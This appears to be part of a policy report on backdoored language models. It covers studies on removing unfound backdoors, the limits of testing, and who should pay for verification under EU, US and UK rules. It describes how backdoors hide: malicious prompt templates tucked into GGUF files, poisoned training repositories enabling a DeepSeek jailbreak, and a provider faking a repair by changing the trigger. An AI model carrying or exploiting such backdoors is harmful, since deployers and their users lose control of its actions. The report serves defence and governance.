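Two studies from June 2026 suggest that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor they haven't found. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) add a second backdoor with their own trigger, "BadMagic", and then train the model to ignore that trigger. They noticed that different backdoors with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways, so removing one may disable the other.

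Tests of this treatment used versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The unknown backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, and their triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. These triggers worked 55% to 93% of the time before treatment and 0% to 7% afterwards. On Llama, ordinary safety fine-tuning left them working 24% to 88% of the time. The treatment hardly affected the quality of Llama's and Qwen's answers, but Mistral's average score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

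The defender has to guess what the backdoor does. Iwahana and colleagues found that using a dummy backdoor that produced insults didn't reliably remove one that unlocked harmful answers. The water company could build a suitable dummy after catching its agent stealing passwords, but before then it would have had to think of password theft as a possibility. The researchers also didn't test the method against a backdoor designed to resist it.

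*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied how far this effect extends across backdoors with different purposes, using six Llama, Qwen and Gaperon models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The eight backdoors made a model switch to French or German, write positively or negatively, write only in capitals or only in lower case, or say "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which that backdoor's trigger appeared but the passage continued normally.

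In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. But the two fixed sentences still appeared nearly 100% of the time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. Training on clean text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors. In Gaperon, whose developers planted the two language switches during pretraining, removing one switch removed the other. The Gaperon result is encouraging because poisoned web pages would also enter a model during pretraining.

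However, all eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore odd groups of words. A trigger such as a pump's name in an ordinary maintenance file would look quite different.

Li and colleagues instead search for strings of text that make a harmful request look harmless inside the model, then switch off the 0.1% of neurons most involved in this effect. Across six open models, this cut the backdoors' success rates by more than 95%, which would take a rate of 80% below 4%, and preserved about 97% of normal performance. The method searches for triggers that unlock harmful answers, so it might miss one that makes an agent misuse its tools.

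Tests after a repair can't prove that it worked. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 prompts for each trigger in their main tests. Even if none of those prompts sets off the backdoor, its true success rate could be as high as 3% (0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Defenders who never find the real trigger can't run such a test. Zingg and colleagues consider fine-tuning and similar light repairs unreliable, and warn that these sometimes only make a fault harder to find. In their view, the only certain way to remove a fault is to retrain the model from scratch, which for a poisoned model would also mean leaving out the poisoned data.

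### Who can make the repair

Few deployers could retrain a large model, and most would do better to switch to another one. Repair is more worthwhile for a company that has invested in fine-tuning its copy, or for a host with many customers on the same model. *Plato's Form* (2026) proposes that specialists offer backdoor removal as a service. Its method compares a submitted model with patterns learned from pairs of clean and backdoored models, and weakens the parts that match. In tests on two models, the method preserved the performance of clean versions, so a host could in principle apply it to every model as a precaution. But none of these removal studies shows that its method works on a model the size of DeepSeek V3.

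All of these repairs require the weights, so customers of a closed model must rely on the provider to make them. If an outsider or a rogue employee planted the backdoor, this reliance is probably an advantage, because the provider wants to remove it and can search its own training data for the source. If the provider planted the backdoor, it could announce a repair but only change the trigger, and customers who tested the old trigger would find that it no longer worked. The developer of an open-weight model could also publish a false repair, but other people could examine it and release their own, and users would have to decide whose version to trust.

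## Who should carry the burden of verification

Hardly anyone has a legal duty to check an AI model for backdoors. Fedasiuk points out that no regulatory framework assigns liability to people who poison models or to platforms that distribute poisoned models. In practice, checking usually falls to the company that deploys the model, which tends to know the least about how the developer made it.

### Three tests for placing the burden

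The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi considered a similar problem in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers now call this party the least-cost avoider. Suppose a factory could prevent an injury by fitting a $10 guard to a machine, while workers would each need $200 of training to avoid it. If the factory has to pay for injuries, it will fit the guard.

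Cost alone can't decide who should check a model for backdoors, because the party that can do it at the lowest cost may lack the evidence or may have planted the backdoor itself. The decision should also depend on who has the relevant information, such as the training data and the record of who changed the weights, and on whom a customer, court or regulator can hold accountable.

Liability works poorly when victims can't trace the harm to its source. If they identify the source of only one backdoor in ten, a developer that is liable for all the damage can expect to pay for about a tenth of it. Requiring a check before release avoids this problem, but someone must decide what counts as an adequate check.

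### One check or 2,000

Suppose 2,000 companies deploy the same official open-weight model file, and a thorough inspection costs $200,000 (all figures are invented). They could each pay for an inspection, or share one and spend $50 each confirming that their file's hash matches the inspected one.

*separate inspections = 2,000 × $200,000 = $400 million*

*shared inspection = $200,000 + (2,000 × $50) = $300,000*

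The extra $399.7 million would buy little security, because 2,000 teams running the same tools on the same file would mostly miss the same backdoors. A second inspection using a different method would improve security more than 1,999 repeats of the first.

The same figures show why there may be no inspection at all. Suppose the file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor that would cost each deployer $10 million, and the inspection catches one backdoor in five.

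*value of the inspection to one deployer = 0.001 × 0.2 × $10 million = $2,000*

No deployer would spend $200,000 on verification to gain $2,000. Together, the 2,000 deployers would gain $4 million, 20 times the cost, but each would rather someone else paid. Banerjee and Aarne likewise doubt that market incentives alone will fund the research and engineering needed to protect models.

On these figures, a shared inspection is worth its cost once a model has 100 deployers. Inspecting the 200 most popular models on Hugging Face would cost $40 million, while inspecting all two million would cost $400 billion.

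A shared inspection covers the file but not how each company uses it. A deployer may add its own prompt template or adapter, and it connects the model to its own tools and documents. In the earlier water company example, only the company knows that its maintenance files name a particular pump and that its agent can reach stored passwords. If each of the 2,000 deployers spent another $5,000 to test the model in its own setting and restrict its permissions, the total would rise to $10.3 million, still far below $400 million.

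Customers of a closed model can also share an inspection, but they can't do the $50 comparison. Someone would have to inspect every new version and keep confirming that the provider was serving the version that passed.

### Applying the tests

| Party | What it knows | What it can check cheaply | How others can make it pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed provider | Training data, logs and every version it has served | Each version, once for all its customers | Through contracts, fines and lost sales |
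| Open-weight developer | Training data and who changed the weights | Its data and its official files | With difficulty, since it gives the files away and usually disclaims warranties |
| Hub | Who uploaded each file, and when | File formats, signatures and prompt templates | Through regulation in the countries where it operates |
| Host | Which file it runs | That file, once for all its customers | Through its contracts with paying customers |
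| Deployer | Its own prompts, tools and permissions | Its own use of the model | It already bears much of the loss |
| Government | Whatever it can compel others to disclose, and its own intelligence | Widely used models, once for everyone | Through its budget |

A closed provider ranks first on all three tests because it alone holds the evidence, can spread the cost over all its customers, and has revenue to lose. But letting it judge itself is no safeguard if its own executives planted the backdoor. It therefore makes sense for the provider to pay for the check and produce the records, and for someone else to judge the results.

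An open-weight developer is the only party that can vouch for its training data. Banerjee and Aarne report an apparent exception to the clean record of major releases. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and that users could then get past the safeguards of its R1 model. Only DeepSeek could have filtered out that text before training, though it is hard to tell how much the text contributed because DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak anyway.

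Anyone can examine an open-weight model's weights, so the developer doesn't have to do that part of the verification. Hosts are well placed to do it because they sell access to the model, know which file they run and can divide the cost of one inspection among their customers. They should at least be able to say which file they serve, whether anyone has altered it and who has inspected it. Hubs handle far more models and earn nothing directly from most of them, so it is more reasonable to ask them for cheap automated checks than for a full inspection of every upload.

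Only deployers can check their own use, and making them responsible for much more would be wasteful. Governments can pay for inspections that benefit everybody and demand records that no customer would get. But they have their own interests and don't always publish what they find. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official who led the department's AI diplomacy, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The Commerce Department then held back the results for months.

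### What hosts and hubs accept responsibility for

Microsoft sells access to more than 1,900 models through a catalogue called Foundry. It says it has evaluated the models it sells directly. According to its documentation, all others, including Anthropic's models and open models from Hugging Face or Fireworks AI, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". These make up the vast majority of the catalogue, and Microsoft says their providers typically validate them. It advises customers to run their own risk and safety evaluations for both groups.

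This wording separates models by who sells them, not by whether their weights are public or which country they come from. Just Security is therefore only partly right when it treats the wording as a retreat from Microsoft's earlier claim to have tested DeepSeek-R1 and says it covers open-weight Chinese models. In December 2025, RashaudSavage (2025) announced on Microsoft's community site that the company would sell Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking directly, which puts that model in the evaluated group. The newer Kimi K3 is outside that group because it reaches Microsoft's customers through Fireworks (TechNode, 2026), and closed Claude models are outside it too.

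An evaluation by Microsoft doesn't necessarily include a search for hidden triggers. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) describes scans of its "highest-visibility models", including one for backdoors, but its examples of backdoors are unwanted code execution and network calls, which are closer to malware than to a planted behaviour. Microsoft's evaluation tools for customers test for hateful, sexual and violent content, self-harm, copyrighted text and jailbreaks. A customer who follows the advice to evaluate a model could therefore use all of these tools without looking for a backdoor.

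Hugging Face took a narrow view of its responsibility when Pillar Security showed that prompt templates could contain backdoors. Hugging Face's website displayed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean template in that file and a malicious one in the compressed copies that people download. According to *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), Pillar reported this on 6 June 2025, a month before publishing it. A week later, Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. The company planned no immediate change but promised to consider the report in future designs.

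That reply is less sweeping than Fedasiuk suggests, since Hugging Face didn't disclaim all responsibility for the models on its site. But it still leaves users to do checks that Hugging Face could do with less total effort. Hugging Face could display every template, or flag repositories whose templates differ, once for everybody. Otherwise each user has to open the files and compare them.

LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, went further, telling Pillar that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones. But its screen for finding models didn't show the templates, which the program loaded automatically.

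Companies that host Kimi K3 may have more influence over its developer, Moonshot, than a normal open-weight licence would give them. The licence requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A large host could use that agreement to ask for training records or a promise to help investigate a suspected backdoor. Just Security warns that customers may never see the terms.

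### The order to remove DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has dealt with the problem in federal civilian agencies by banning one developer, DeepSeek. Most reports date the order to 24 July 2026, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June. DHS made the order public on 19 October. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), agencies must stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove any they already have, along with other companies' products "built using DeepSeek implementations".

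The DHS order on DeepSeek doesn't cover defence and intelligence procurement or national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek. The order names no other Chinese developer, so it doesn't restrict Qwen or Kimi.

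Most of the department's reasons concern data. DeepSeek stores information on servers in China, collects personal details when people open accounts, and could pass on what federal employees type. None of this would apply to an agency that ran the published weights on its own disconnected servers. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that DHS also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The research DHS cited on vulnerabilities concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app, so the order is not an official finding that the weights contain a backdoor.

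A ban spares agencies from inspecting DeepSeek's models, but they now have to find out which of their suppliers use them. That may be hard, as the Rakuten case showed, even though users there could check the configuration files. An agency that buys a closed product has no such files to check, so it depends on the seller to know and disclose where the model came from.

Agencies can ask for an exception if, for example, removal would disrupt essential work. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that they must apply within 60 days of the order being issued and explain how they would reduce the risk. If DHS counts from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public learned of the order, so a supplier that first read about it in October would have been too late to ask an agency to apply. Until removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor their traffic and strengthen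 their logging, which would be sensible with any model.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, but it puts the fewest on the open-weight developers whose models are hardest to trace. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities, including details of the training process, and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from both duties. It must still publish a summary of its training content, but this is unlikely to reveal 250 poisoned documents.

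The exemption applies only if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution. Kimi K3's licence might not qualify, since large hosts need a separate agreement. The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must evaluate and adversarially test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply, although developers have until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

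The Act contains little that applies to redistributors. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁴. Paxton-Fear's $100 backdoor would fall far below any such threshold. Although computing power is a reasonable measure of how much a modification adds to a model's abilities, it is a very poor guide to whether the modification is malicious.

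The Act comes closest to requiring a backdoor check in its rules for high-risk systems, which include some systems used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that Article 15(5) requires technical measures against data and model poisoning "where appropriate". A draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, repeats this and includes measures to detect poisoning. But the duty applies to the whole system, not directly to the model inside it. The EU's Joint Research Centre says that a system may comply if other safeguards reduce the risk enough. A company could therefore satisfy the rule by restricting what an agent can do, without inspecting the weights. Because inspection is so unreliable, that may be a better use of the company's money.

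The EU has also deferred parts of the Act, apparently including the high-risk rules. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026) predicts that the deferred rules will remain inactive through 2027 and 2028, and that product liability will take effect first.

That liability comes from the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. Under the EU text, this holds whether the software runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, so downloaded and API models are treated alike. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they weren't negligent. The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case and can extend liability to online platforms, according to Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024).

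Wolf Theiss, another law firm, notes that the directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity but covers open-source software that a company supplies commercially. A volunteer who posts a compressed model would probably escape liability. The liability of a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service is less clear. A firm that builds a free model into a product it sells would be the manufacturer of that product, so it would have a reason to ask where the model came from.

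The directive compensates consumers, according to a chart from the privacy association IAPP (2024), so it wouldn't help the water company recover the cost of its stolen passwords. It also doesn't require anyone to look for backdoors in advance. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, sets security requirements for connected products and applies in full from December 2027. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a court may consider a breach of those requirements when deciding whether a product was defective.

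Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade news site The Paypers. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. None of these laws specifically requires a check for backdoors, but whistleblower protections might make an engineer who found one more willing to report it, and an Illinois auditor might look for one if the developer's framework covered the risk. The three laws also don't cover a private individual who uploads altered weights.

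The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is only voluntary, but it comes closer to what an investigator would need. It identifies data poisoning as a distinctive risk of AI. According to a summary by Lewis Silkin (2025), it recommends that developers publish hashes of model components and record where and when they collected public training data. It also recommends a log of changes to system prompts, which would have been useful in the Grok cases, and repeated evaluations of models after release.

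### Rules for hubs and certificates for weights

Fedasiuk wants the US Commerce Department to treat model hubs as part of the country's technology supply chain. The department could then require hubs to document where models come from and to scan for known signs of poisoning. He also wants Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of models, though he admits it is unclear how to divide liability between a hub and a developer.

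Hubs could do some of this with little effort by blocking files whose hashes match known malicious ones, checking developers' signatures and warning users about altered templates. Scanning for known signs would be less effective against a new backdoor or a slightly altered copy of an old one. Fedasiuk himself expects sophisticated attackers to move to platforms beyond American control, and warns that each extra requirement may push developers towards hubs with no screening. He aims to make casual poisoning harder, which is realistic given how easy it is now.

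He also suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offer a certificate for weights, modelled on those that Underwriters Laboratories gives to electrical goods. But someone planting a backdoor can study the certification test and design around it, which isn't a concern with ordinary electrical faults. Fedasiuk concedes that no certificate can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor.

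A certificate can increase expected losses if it leads buyers to relax their safeguards. Suppose a company limits an uncertified agent's access so that a backdoor could do at most $1 million of damage, but gives a certified agent enough access to do $10 million. If the certification test catches one backdoor in five, the certified agent is 20% less likely to have one, but the expected loss is eight times as high (0.8 × 10). A useful certificate would therefore state which kinds of backdoor the inspectors looked for and how often their method finds them, and identify the exact file by its hash.

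### Federal testing standards

Just Security's essay proposes that NIST work with American developers on standards for trustworthy models, and that CAISI regularly test models against them. The standards would cover jailbreaks, agent hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, for both open and closed models. The essay estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a solid testing operation. If each inspection cost $200,000, a hypothetical figure used here for illustration, checking the 200 most popular open-weight models once would use two thirds of that budget.

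NIST can't make its standards binding, but they often become so. Its guidance on protecting sensitive government information, SP 800-171, started as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. According to the essay, cloud companies will probably adopt model standards first, to satisfy demanding customers, and government buyers will follow. The Commerce Department could then use the test results to justify restrictions on particular developers or types of model. It has already banned Kaspersky's antivirus software on the grounds that Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services.

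A testing programme run by one government could look like protectionism, so the essay proposes testing jointly with allies. The United States and Britain did this with Kimi K3 and published an assessment soon after the model's release. Dillingham and colleagues raise the concern that American agencies may be reluctant to expose a model loyal to their own government. Joint testing would also help with this problem, because British testers might be less reluctant, although allies do keep each other's secrets.

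The weak point is the essay's claim that backdoors can be measured in the same way as the other traits. A tester can count how many malicious requests a model complies with and set a limit. But if a search finds no backdoors, that only shows that the methods used didn't detect any, and a model with a well-hidden one would pass. Under the plan, a model that met the standards "would be considered safe", which current detection methods can't justify.

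### Mandatory testing before release

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In June 2026, he called for outside testers and for government power to block models that fail, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. In his July post for Anthropic, he says the tests should cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, but he doesn't mention backdoors. Alignment tests might reveal a secret loyalty, but the cyber and biological tests measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a bioweapon, and a backdoored model can have ordinary abilities.

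Testing before release also suits open-weight models better than closed ones, because the tested file stays the same. For closed models, the rule would need to cover updates and hidden instructions as well, which Amodei's post doesn't discuss.

Critics see a commercial motive. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would benefit from rules that it can afford to follow but start-ups and open-model developers can't. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that closed laboratories stand to gain from more scrutiny of open-weight models. Amodei replies that the tests should apply to both kinds of model and exempt less capable ones entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. He also opposes banning open weights.

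Exempting small developers from testing would address much of the complaint about cost, but the rules would then miss the attacks that take the fewest resources. Most altered copies on a hub come from people who would be exempt, so any protection for users would have to come from the hubs.

### Auditors with access to closed models

For a closed model, an outside auditor with white-box access, paid by the provider, best fits the three tests. The auditor would need the weights, the training data and the records of who changed them. The auditor would also need to be able to return without notice to check that the company was still serving the model that had been audited.

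Voluntary promises are a poor substitute for verification. Özcan and colleagues note that outsiders can't verify whether companies follow their published safety frameworks or whether the frameworks work. They cite Meta, which released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework.

An auditor that depends on the developer for its income may hesitate to report bad news. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, defines an "independent external" party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. Auditors could meet that standard if a regulator chose them and paid them from fees collected from providers. The code also counts senior management among possible insider threats, which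 is a reason for auditors not to report only to the chief executive.

The companies also have a legitimate objection, because every auditor with access to the weights is another person who could steal or alter them. That danger would be smaller if auditors worked on the provider's premises, with read-only access and a log of everything they opened, but the provider would then control the machines they rely on.

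Nobody knows how good such auditors would be, but regulators could test them using the results of exercises that Banerjee and Aarne recommend. In these government-led exercises, intelligence agencies would test laboratories' security and private companies would try to poison leading models. If regulators gave an auditor 30 models with planted backdoors, mixed with clean ones, and the auditor found six, customers would know that it had about a 20% chance of catching a backdoor of those kinds. The exercise would have to include new kinds each year, or auditors would learn to find only the ones in the test.

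The Code of Practice also puts part of the burden on developers after something goes wrong. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. They must include an analysis of the cause and keep the incident records for at least five years. A closed provider can do this from its own logs. The developer of an open-weight model may first hear of an incident from a customer it didn't know about, so the Code asks developers to give outsiders a direct way to report incidents.
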